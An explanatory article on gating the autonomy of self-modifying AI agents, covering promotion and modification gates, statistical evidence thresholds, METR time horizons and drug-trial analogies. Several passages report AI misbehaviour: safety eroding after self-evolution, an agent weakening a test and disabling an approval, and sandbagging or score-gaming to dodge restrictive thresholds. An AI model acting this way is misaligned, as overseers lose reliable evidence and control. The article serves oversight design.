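# Capability gates for staged autonomy in self-modifying AI agents

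## What a capability gate is and what self-modification changes

A capability gate is a decision point at which an AI agent must meet set criteria to gain more freedom to act, more resources, or permission to keep a change it has made to itself. An agent that doesn't meet them stays as it was. Driving tests and probation periods work in much the same way. But some AI agents can now rewrite parts of themselves, so the version that uses the new freedom or resources may not be the version that passed the test.

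An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. A coding agent given a bug report, for example, searches the code base, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). The harness is everything around the model that shapes the agent: prompts, memory, tools, code and workflow. Much of an agent's ability comes from the harness. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on applying the methods of coding agents to robots, what a software agent can do depends largely on its tools, the tests it must pass and the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) it runs in.

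### Permission and ability

An agent's capability is what it is able to do, and its autonomy is how much it may do without human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, although people often assume that a more capable agent will act more on its own. An agent that can only do arithmetic but runs unsupervised all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each step. The full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how one imaginary agent with a fixed model and fixed tools would handle the same research request at five levels of autonomy, each defined by the user's role.

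| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work side by side; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works; the user comments and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone; the user clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
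| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces the idea of such a scale back to a ten-level version that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment.

A lower autonomy level does not always mean lower risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn revenue by itself and a level 4 agent that must wait for approval. If the user simply approves, the two agents carry about the same risk. The approval step protects people only if the user sometimes refuses, and they list rubber-stamping by disengaged users among the open problems of level 4.

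The same essay proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and its environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. This format is modeled on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The outside body would then run its own private tests before issuing the certificate or asking the developer to revise.

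Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. This fits a little awkwardly with the essay's main claim, because one agent may fail unaided because it is too weak and another because its developer built it to stop and ask, yet both would get the same level. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that can edit its own instructions, since a one-line edit could stop it from asking without changing its ability.

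A certificate covers one specification in one environment, and a change to either can void it. In the essay's example, a developer who adds a tool that can manipulate a database would have to repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change is minor. That seems workable for a product that its makers update every few months, but much less so for an agent that revises its own prompts several times a day. Somebody would still have to judge which revisions are minor.

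### What an agent can change about itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness, training or weights, or to its successor. Most of the code that coding agents write does not qualify. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that shares its main title with the robotics paper, counts only changes that persist and alter how the agent solves later tasks. For example, an agent modifies itself when it repairs its own file-search tool, but not when it repairs a payroll program.

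Self-modifying AI is an older idea than language models, and it is now ordinary engineering. The Gödel machine, an early theoretical design, rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite worthwhile. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent revises all the source code that runs it, including its system prompt and tools, while the underlying model stays frozen. A fixed interface outside that code calls the model, executes commands and records the whole run. Earlier systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also let coding agents rewrite their own code bases.

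AI companies are handing a growing share of AI development to their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company concedes that volume of code is a crude measure. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites a more relevant figure, that AI now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that concern inference, the running of trained models.

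The effect on the pace of progress is harder to measure. After examining Anthropic for 11 weeks, the evaluation group METR estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

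People still take part in most of this work. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Ginns and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases where an AI system conceives, carries out, evaluates and integrates a change to itself or its successor, with no human taking part at any step. A gate on self-modification removes the agent's control over the evaluation and integration steps.

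How far an old test result still applies after a change depends on what changed. Changes to prompts and memory look the mildest, because the underlying model stays the same. Tests of what the model knows probably do carry over, but tests of how the agent behaves may not. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. In its experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of a software benchmark and distilled strategies from its own past attempts. It was then given requests for harmful code, with those strategies in view. The agent had refused 99.4% of such requests before the three rounds. Afterwards, with its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that ended in a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fewer than half of the requests it let through ended in a successful attack,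 so the fall in refusals somewhat overstates the practical harm. The numbers are a poor guide to current systems because they come from 2025 models and one agent, but they do show that a safety test run before the memory filled up can be badly wrong about the agent afterwards. Memory is also hard to gate, because an agent adds to it during ordinary work without anyone having to propose a change.

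New tools cause a different problem. They let the agent do things it could not do when it was tested, so the old result does not cover those actions. The tools may also be unsafe. Shao and colleagues report that agents building their own tools created and reused ones with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and that agents fetching tools from outside failed to spot and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

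Edits to the harness's code and workflow are easier to check in one respect, because a reviewer can see exactly which lines changed and rerun the old tests. This only works if the tests haven't changed. If the agent can edit the tests along with the code, passing all of them may show very little.

When an agent changes its own weights, there is no readable list of altered lines to review, so it is safest to assume that every earlier test of its conduct needs repeating. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from tasks or data it generates itself, and found that safety scores fell in all the models trained on self-generated data. One agent trained to operate a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training itself on its own failures, it carried out such instructions and was no longer wary of phishing.

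A successor is even further removed from the agent that was tested, because it may be a new model. Tests of the old agent are then only indirect evidence about the successor, because they measured the system that built it. Ginns and colleagues would let routine AI research run at full speed but require human sign-off, based on a written case, before an AI system changes the next model's training process or the evaluations used to judge it. A person would always have to approve creating or promoting a successor.

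### Two gates and a running example

In a hypothetical example, a software company has a coding agent that maintains its products and can also edit its own harness. The company sets up four stages. Each stage is a fixed set of permissions and resource limits that the agent works under until the next decision.

1. The agent proposes changes only, and people decide whether to apply them.
2. The agent acts in a sandbox, on copies of the company's systems with no route to the real ones.
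3. The agent acts on live systems, and a person reviews its work before it takes effect.
4. The agent acts on live systems without review and has its own computing budget.

The stages do not match the five levels exactly. The agent might run at level 5 inside the sandbox, which Feng and colleagues think careful developers may be able to justify in a closed environment, and then return to level 4 at the third stage, when the reviewer returns. The damage a mistake can do grows with each stage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale closer to these stages, running from observing, through proposing, acting after approval and acting alone within bounds, to delegating authority to subordinate agents. The fourth stage as described does not address delegation. An agent with a computing budget could perhaps spend it on starting other agents, and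 the company would need to decide beforehand whether to allow that.

The promotion gate is the decision whether to move the agent to a stage with more autonomy or resources. The example has three promotion gates. The modification gate is the decision whether to keep a proposed self-modification, and it can come up at any stage, many times a day. It compares the incumbent (the version now in use) with the candidate (the changed version that would replace it). The robotics paper has such a gate, which admits a new tool or workflow to the next version only after static checks (automatic inspection of the code without running it), regression tests and an official evaluator.

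Suppose the company had only promotion gates. Version 12 of the agent passes its tests and moves to live systems. A month later, version 30 is running there on the basis of version 12's results, with a different memory and three new tools. If the company had only a modification gate, it would check every edit, but only against the agent's current work, and an edit that is harmless at one stage can be harmful at the next. For example, the rule "if a command fails, keep repeating it" is harmless in a sandbox but could charge a customer nine times on a live payment system. The company therefore needs a modification gate to make sure the evidence applies to the version in use, and a promotion gate to check whether that version is fit for work with consequences it has not yet faced.

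Some edits belong at both gates. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then grants a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. Calling all three "self-improvement" would hide the fact that the last two are promotions, because they increase the agent's autonomy even though they were made as harness edits. For its autonomy stages to be meaningful, a company has to keep permissions where the agent cannot edit them and send any request to widen them to the promotion gate.

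Either gate can fail in three ways. It can pass an agent or a change that does not meet the criterion (a false acceptance). At the last promotion in the example, this error puts an unfit agent on live systems with nobody reviewing it. The gate can also block an agent that was ready. This error is harder to notice, because nobody sees the work the agent would have done, and it gives staff a reason to bypass the gate. Finally, a verdict can be correct when it is given but later go out of date, as version 12's did. More testing before the verdict makes the first two errors rarer, but to keep the verdict current the company has to test again or limit what the agent may change between tests.

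## What a milestone should measure and how much evidence it needs

"Ready for more autonomy" is too vague to test, so two engineers can watch the same agent for a month and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is ready. To make readiness testable, a company has to specify, before it sees any results, a quantity to measure, the population of tasks to measure it on, a rule for scoring each task, a threshold, and an analysis that turns the scores into a pass or a fail.

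### Fixing the criterion in advance

For the last promotion in the coding example, after which nobody would review the agent's live work, one criterion might be:

- Quantity: how often the agent loses or corrupts customer data.
- Task population: maintenance tickets drawn at random from the past six months, across all products.
- Scoring rule: a task fails if it damages any customer record, even if the agent repairs the record afterwards. A run that crashes halfway still counts.
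- Threshold: fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 tasks.
- Analysis: a 95% upper confidence bound, calculated once, after a fixed number of tasks. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a result as good as the observed one would turn up less than 5% of the time.

Without a written scoring rule, someone who wanted the agent promoted could decide later that a corrupted record didn't count because the agent had repaired it. Choosing a measure after seeing the results also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose an unfit agent has a 5% chance of passing each of five independent measures, and the company goes by whichever looks best. The chance of wrongly accepting the agent is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Stopping a test as soon as the results look good also raises the chance of a false acceptance.

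*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) builds such rules into a procedure for approving self-modifications. The company keeps three pools of test material: one for unrestricted use in improving the agent, one for comparing designs during development, and one for the final test. It freezes the candidate and commits to the measures and the analysis before opening the final pool. If a result from that pool later helps to change the candidate, the material can no longer be used for final tests, and the changed version needs a fresh sample. Lonkar checked the statistics only in a simulation, so nobody yet knows how much the procedure would slow down development.

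### Four properties that need separate thresholds

A company deciding on a promotion needs to know at least four things about the agent and its surroundings.

| Property | What the company needs to know | A measure for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the agent do the work? | Share of tickets it resolves correctly |
| Reliability | How often does it fail badly over many varied tasks? | Serious failures per 10,000 tickets |
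| Respect for limits | Does it keep to its permissions when breaking them would help? | Attempts to skip a required approval |
| Reversibility | Can somebody undo the harm, and how fast? | Share of permitted actions that staff can undo within an hour |

An agent that resolves 97% of its tickets is competent, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 3% were harmless failures or wiped databases. Respect for limits is harder to observe in ordinary work, because the agent seldom gains anything by breaking a rule. To test it, the company has to set up tasks in which breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish.

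Reversibility depends mostly on the action and its surroundings. Lonkar points out that rolling an agent back restores its configuration but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. The company can undo a bad prompt edit in seconds, but it can't unsend an email to 40,000 customers.

Averaging the four scores would hide a failure on the most important one, respect for limits. An agent that scores 98 for competence, 95 for reliability, 90 for reversibility and 60 for respect for limits averages about 86, which would clear a bar of 85. Its high competence doesn't make up for the low score, because a more able agent can do more damage when it ignores its limits. Lonkar's procedure checks tool permissions, resource ceilings and required approvals separately from the scoring, and rejects a candidate that fails any of these checks, whatever its scores. Each check has a named owner and a set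 action on failure. Lonkar would let trained classifiers help sort cases, but not serve as the only safeguard against an unacceptable violation.

Some trade-offs are still reasonable. For example, a company can tolerate more failures in a sandbox, where it can undo nearly everything. But it should make that trade-off when it sets the stage's thresholds, not afterwards by letting one good score make up for a bad one.

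### Permissive and restrictive thresholds

A permissive threshold is a score at which the agent gets more freedom. A restrictive threshold is a score that triggers added safeguards or a halt because the agent could do serious harm. The same ability score can serve as either, since an agent good enough at finding bugs to maintain a payment system alone is probably also good enough to find ways of breaking into one.

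Permissive and restrictive thresholds call for opposite treatment of uncertainty. For a permissive threshold, the cautious rule is to promote the agent only if the low end of the plausible range clears the bar. For a restrictive threshold, the cautious rule is to add the safeguards as soon as the high end reaches the bar.

A restrictive threshold in Anthropic's safety policy shows why a milestone needs a rule for handling uncertain measurements. Under the July 2026 version, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains the difference (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR estimates a twofold speed-up, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards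 Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic is at the threshold by the best estimate, well short of it if the low end must reach two, and past it if the high end is enough. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Fixing a rule for handling the range before METR began its work would have reduced the room for disagreement.

The two kinds of threshold also give an agent opposite reasons to distort its score. It has reason to look more able than it is to gain freedom, for example by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and reason to do badly on purpose (sandbagging) to avoid a halt. If one ability score serves both purposes, the company can't tell whether to expect it to be too high or too low. It would do better to base promotions mainly on reliability and respect for limits, and to keep ability scores for the restrictive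 thresholds. Testers would then know to suspect ability scores of being too low.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do, and an obvious candidate for a milestone. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first times skilled people on each task. Then it runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

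ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The constant α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

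*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026. Time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They did less well on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

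At this pace, a restrictive threshold set at twice the horizon of today's best model gives a company less than four months to prepare its safeguards. The pace is also better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If a company sets a gate at "a horizon of 20 hours" without specifying how to calculate it, the same agent could pass or fail depending on the method.

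Long tasks are also scarce. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the result for Claude Opus 4.6 on that suite at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and the November set adds longer tasks.

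### Why 50% success is no licence

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. For unsupervised work, a company would want to know the length of task at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, or more. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that failures arrive at a constant rate, so that each extra minute of work carries the same risk. With a 50% horizon H, the chance of success on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/H). Setting this equal to 0.99 gives

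t = H × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0145 H

For H = 27 hours, t is about 23 minutes at 99% success and a little over two minutes at 99.9%. Even at 99%, an agent that handled 200 tasks a day would fail about two of them.

The constant-rate assumption turns out to be generous. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5, an older model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%. A curve of METR's type through both measured points puts the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, compared with two minutes at a constant rate. If the newest models had a curve of the same shape, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about six minutes at 99%, not 23. That is a long extrapolation from one old model, but it suggests that 23 minutes is optimistic.

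The assumption fails because an agent will fail some tasks whatever their length. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. The paper also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI systems. The 23-minute estimate falls in that range, where length is a poor predictor of success.

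METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's time horizons may also overstate how well agents do on real work, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with the success rates that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The true gap could be much smaller, because the projections are converted from another capability index and real work may include requests that nobody could complete. Even so, the company in the example should count serious failures on its own tickets, rather than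 use a public time horizon, to decide whether its agent can work without review.

### From a clean test to the size of the next stage

Suppose the agent completes n tasks with no serious failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n ≈ 3/p. To show that the agent has fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, the company needs about 30,000 clean tasks. A METR evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. If all those runs were clean and independent, they would show only that serious failures were rarer than 3 in 1,000.

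One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a plan that allows for one failure has to include about 47,000 tasks from the start. A company that runs 30,000 tasks, sees a failure and then decides to add 17,000 more is no longer using the test it planned.

The same bound limits how large the next stage should be. After n clean tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the expected number of failures over m further tasks could be as high as 3m/n. If the company will accept at most one expected failure, m can be at most n/3. So 30,000 clean tasks justify a stage of about 10,000 tasks, after which the company has to reassess. If those are clean too, and neither the agent nor its work has changed, the total is 40,000 and the next stage can have about 13,000 tasks. The total grows by a third with each clean stage, so it takes eight stages to increase it tenfold.

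One expected failure is a fairly loose limit. If the true failure rate equaled the bound, the chance of at least one serious failure during the stage would be 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company could allow only about n/58 more tasks, or roughly 500 after 30,000 clean ones. The right limit depends on how much harm a failure would do, and the stricter one seems easier to defend for an unreviewed agent with access to customer data.

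For software agents, checking the 30,000 runs takes longer than completing them. If each run takes ten minutes, a hundred copies of the agent can finish in about two days, but a person who spent ten minutes checking each run would need 5,000 hours. If the company uses an automatic checker that catches only half of the serious failures, finding none in n runs supports an upper bound of 6/n on the serious failure rate rather than 3/n.

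Thirty thousand different tasks may also be hard to find. Suppose the company has 300 suitable tickets and runs the agent 100 times on each. If runs of the same ticket always end the same way, the company has only 300 independent results, and the bound is 1 in 100. If the runs are only partly correlated, they provide more evidence than that, but still far less than 30,000 different tasks would. In a statistical model like the one Nguyen and Fithian use, with a correlation of one half, 100 clean runs of one ticket count about as much as five clean runs of different tickets. The whole test is then equivalent to about 1,500 independent tasks, and the bound is about 1 in 500.

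Failures can also share a cause outside the tasks. For example, a supplier may introduce a date format in March that the agent mishandles. Hundreds of tasks could then fail on the same morning, and no amount of testing in February would have revealed the problem. Spreading the test over time, products and conditions helps somewhat, but only with causes that appear during the test.

### What testing cannot prove

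Butler and Finelli described this problem for flight controls and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for such systems was about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by the zero-failure test takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They also considered having several independently written versions check each other, but the reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, and establishing that would take the same infeasible amount of testing.

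Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their rule of thumb is that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. This fits the stage-size calculation, in which a new stage as long as the whole record so far has about an even chance of finishing without a failure.

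Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure test to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The developers would presumably have changed the software many times by then, so the early miles would no longer be good evidence about the cars on the road.

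Software agents have one testing advantage over cars and aircraft, which is that a company can run thousands of copies at once on simulated work. This makes it feasible to show a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000, and perhaps 1 in 100,000. It doesn't help with failures so rare, or so dependent on real conditions, that no simulation includes them.

For those failures, the company can limit the damage instead. It can keep whatever the agent deletes in a holding area for 30 days, send each release to 1% of customers first, and cap refunds at $200 per task. Caps also make the failure bound more useful. At 1 failure in 10,000, the company should expect one failure in 10,000 tasks, and the cap limits the loss from a bad refund to $200 when it would otherwise be unknown. But failures may share a cause, and a thousand wrong refunds in one night could cost $200,000. The company therefore also needs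 a daily limit on total refunds and a rule that stops all copies of the agent after the first serious failure.

Caps like these are easier to verify than a failure rate. Staff can test whether the payment system rejects a refund of $201. Like permissions, the caps have to be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

### Carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

All this evidence is about one version of the agent. After a self-modification, the company will want to keep as much of it as it can, especially if the change looks like an improvement. It may be tempted to argue that the new version deserves at least as much confidence as the old one, because the old one has a good record and the new one is surely no worse.

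*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) shows that an assessor who starts from the old software's record and adds failure-free tests of the new version can overestimate the new version's reliability. This can happen even if the assessor is certain that the new version is more reliable than the old one.

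For example, suppose the company thinks the incumbent's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 tasks or one in 10,000. The agent then rewrites its error handling. If the incumbent's rate was one in 100, the candidate's is one in 1,000. If it was one in 10,000, the rate doesn't change, so the candidate can't be worse than the incumbent. The candidate then completes 1,000 tasks without a failure.

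Suppose the company judges the candidate by its beliefs about the incumbent. A version that fails once in 100 tasks would have almost no chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, so the company concludes that it has the good kind, with a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. But the repair improved the agent, which also made its remaining fault harder to detect. The bad kind of candidate fails only once in 1,000 tasks and has a 37% chance of passing the test. Including that possibility raises the estimated failure rate to about 3.6 in 10,000, more than three times the company's figure.

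The paper proposes using only the beliefs about the improvement that the assessor can defend and assuming the worst about everything else, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. For an agent that edits itself daily, the belief that an edit can only help counts as some evidence but doesn't replace fresh tests. The old record carries over fully only if the company can show that the edit could not have affected the behaviour in question. The company could probably show this for a new colour scheme in the agent's reports, but not for a new memory.

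### A published scale with numerical gates

Few general scales of autonomy use numbers, but *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does. It has ten axes, each running from 0 to 1, including autonomy, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision and economic throughput. Each level has a minimum on most axes. The fourth of the six levels, "Baby AGI", requires at least 0.75 for autonomy, 0.7 for planning and 0.4 for self-revision, among other minimums.

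Much of Chojecki's test design is good practice. The thresholds are public, and the testers fix the tasks, scoring and resource limits throughout the comparison. An agent gets credit for a self-modification only if it improves by more than a frozen copy tested alongside it. In Chojecki's example, the agent rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the frozen copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the credited gain is 0.04. The gain must also disappear when testers remove the change. To count as self-improving, the agent must keep at least 80% of its baseline score for seven days while testers alter the interfaces and libraries it relies on and nobody repairs it.

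However, the scale has serious gaps as a gate for granting autonomy. Safety incidents count only on the axis for physical robots, which has zero weight for software agents, so a coding agent could reach the highest levels without anyone measuring whether it respects limits. The autonomy axis measures the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, so an agent that stops to ask permission would tend to score lower. The self-revision axis gives more credit for a change when fewer people helped check it. If the agent proposes and carries out a change and people do all the checking, the change earns two thirds of the credit it would earn with no people involved. A company that promoted agents on this basis would favour those whose changes had less human review.

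The overall score is a geometric mean, which Chojecki chose because it penalizes agents with uneven scores. The penalty is mild unless an axis is at or near zero. With nine equally weighted axes, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 still give an overall score of 0.80. The separate minimums do more to prevent a strength from hiding a weakness, but they cover only properties that have an axis.

The rules also require little evidence, with a minimum of five tasks in each family. If an agent passes all five, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 45%. The paper doesn't connect any threshold to a level of harm. Its worked examples are synthetic, and it doesn't explain why the threshold for planning should be 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.8.

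The scale may be more useful for restrictive thresholds. It measures what an agent can do alone, including how fast it improves itself, and a high level would be a good reason to add safeguards. The company would still need its own counts of serious failures and broken limits to decide whether the coding agent may work on live systems without review.

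## Trial phases and stopping rules borrowed from medicine

Drug regulators have spent decades working out how to give a drug to more people in steps while its effects are still uncertain and evidence is coming in. A company that gives agents more autonomy in stages can borrow the order of the steps and the statistical methods for checking results partway through a test. Some of this doesn't carry over to agents, though, because they aren't chemicals.

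### Drug testing as a series of gates

Before testing a drug on people, its developer tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Human trials follow in three phases. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve the drug. In a fourth phase, doctors and companies keep watching for harm while the drug is on sale.

| Gate | Question | Usual exposure | What the drug must show | Share that moves on |
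|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 people | A dose with acceptable side effects | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients? | Up to several hundred | Signs of benefit at a tolerable dose | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat a placebo or the usual treatment? | About 300 to 3,000 | Convincing benefit that outweighs the harm | 58% |
| Review | Does the evidence justify approval? | No new patients | A complete and credible record | 91% |
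| Phase 4 | Which harms were too rare or slow to show up? | Everyone who takes it | Nothing further, but the regulator can withdraw it | – |

The percentages come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), for which the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, and its partners followed more than 12,000 phase transitions. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 8% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) puts the figure at 13.8%, using different data and a different counting method. Some drugs drop out for lack of money, so the rates don't reflect only how often drugs fail their tests.

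Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, although every drug in it has passed phase 1. A drug that people tolerate may still do nothing for them. Similarly, an agent that breaks nothing in a sandbox may still write poor fixes for live systems with quirks the sandbox lacked.

The coding agent's four stages line up with drug testing roughly as follows. The numbers for the first two stages are placeholders.

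| Stage | Nearest part of drug testing | Question | Exposure limit | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposes changes | Laboratory work | Are its ideas sound? | A person applies every change | Staff accept 450 of 500 proposals as written |
| 2. Acts in a sandbox | Animal studies | Can it finish whole tasks without breaking things? | Copies only | No serious failure in 3,000 tasks |
| 3. Acts live, with review | Phases 1 to 3 | Does its work hold up on real systems? | A share of tickets, raised in steps | Fewer than 5% of tickets need correction; no serious failure in 30,000 tasks, mostly replays of old tickets |
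| 4. Acts live, alone | Approval and phase 4 | Which failures were too rare to show up earlier? | Caps on refunds, deletions and computing | None; harm sends it back to stage 3 |

All three human phases fall within the third stage, which suggests the company should split that stage into smaller steps. Patients in a phase 3 trial take the drug, whereas in stage 3 a reviewer catches most bad changes before they reach a customer. This difference matters for safety because, for customers, the first unreviewed ticket in stage 4 is closer to a first human dose than to a drug approval.

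### Raising the dose in steps

In March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an experimental antibody. The dose was a five-hundredth of one that animals had tolerated. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, too close together to see how the first man reacted before dosing the others, and all six became critically ill. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) describes the cases. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to others.

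The equivalent for the coding agent is to start stage 4 with a single copy working on one product, one ticket at a time, with a fresh backup. Starting a hundred copies at once would repeat the London mistake. The wait before starting more copies has to be as long as the harm takes to appear. Someone will notice a crashed server in seconds, but may not notice a wrong invoice until the end of the month.

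After the first patient, many cancer trials raise the dose by the 3+3 rule:

1. Give the dose to three patients.
2. If none has a severe reaction, move to the next dose.
3. If one does, treat three more at the same dose. Move up only if none of the new three reacts severely.
4. If two or more react severely at any point, stop raising the dose.

Suppose a dose causes severe reactions in a share p of patients. The chance that the rule leads to a higher dose is the chance of no reactions in three patients, plus the chance of one reaction in three followed by none in three:

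(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

If a dose severely harms three patients in ten (p = 0.3), the trial still moves up to the next dose with probability 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49%.

| Patients with severe reactions at this dose | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

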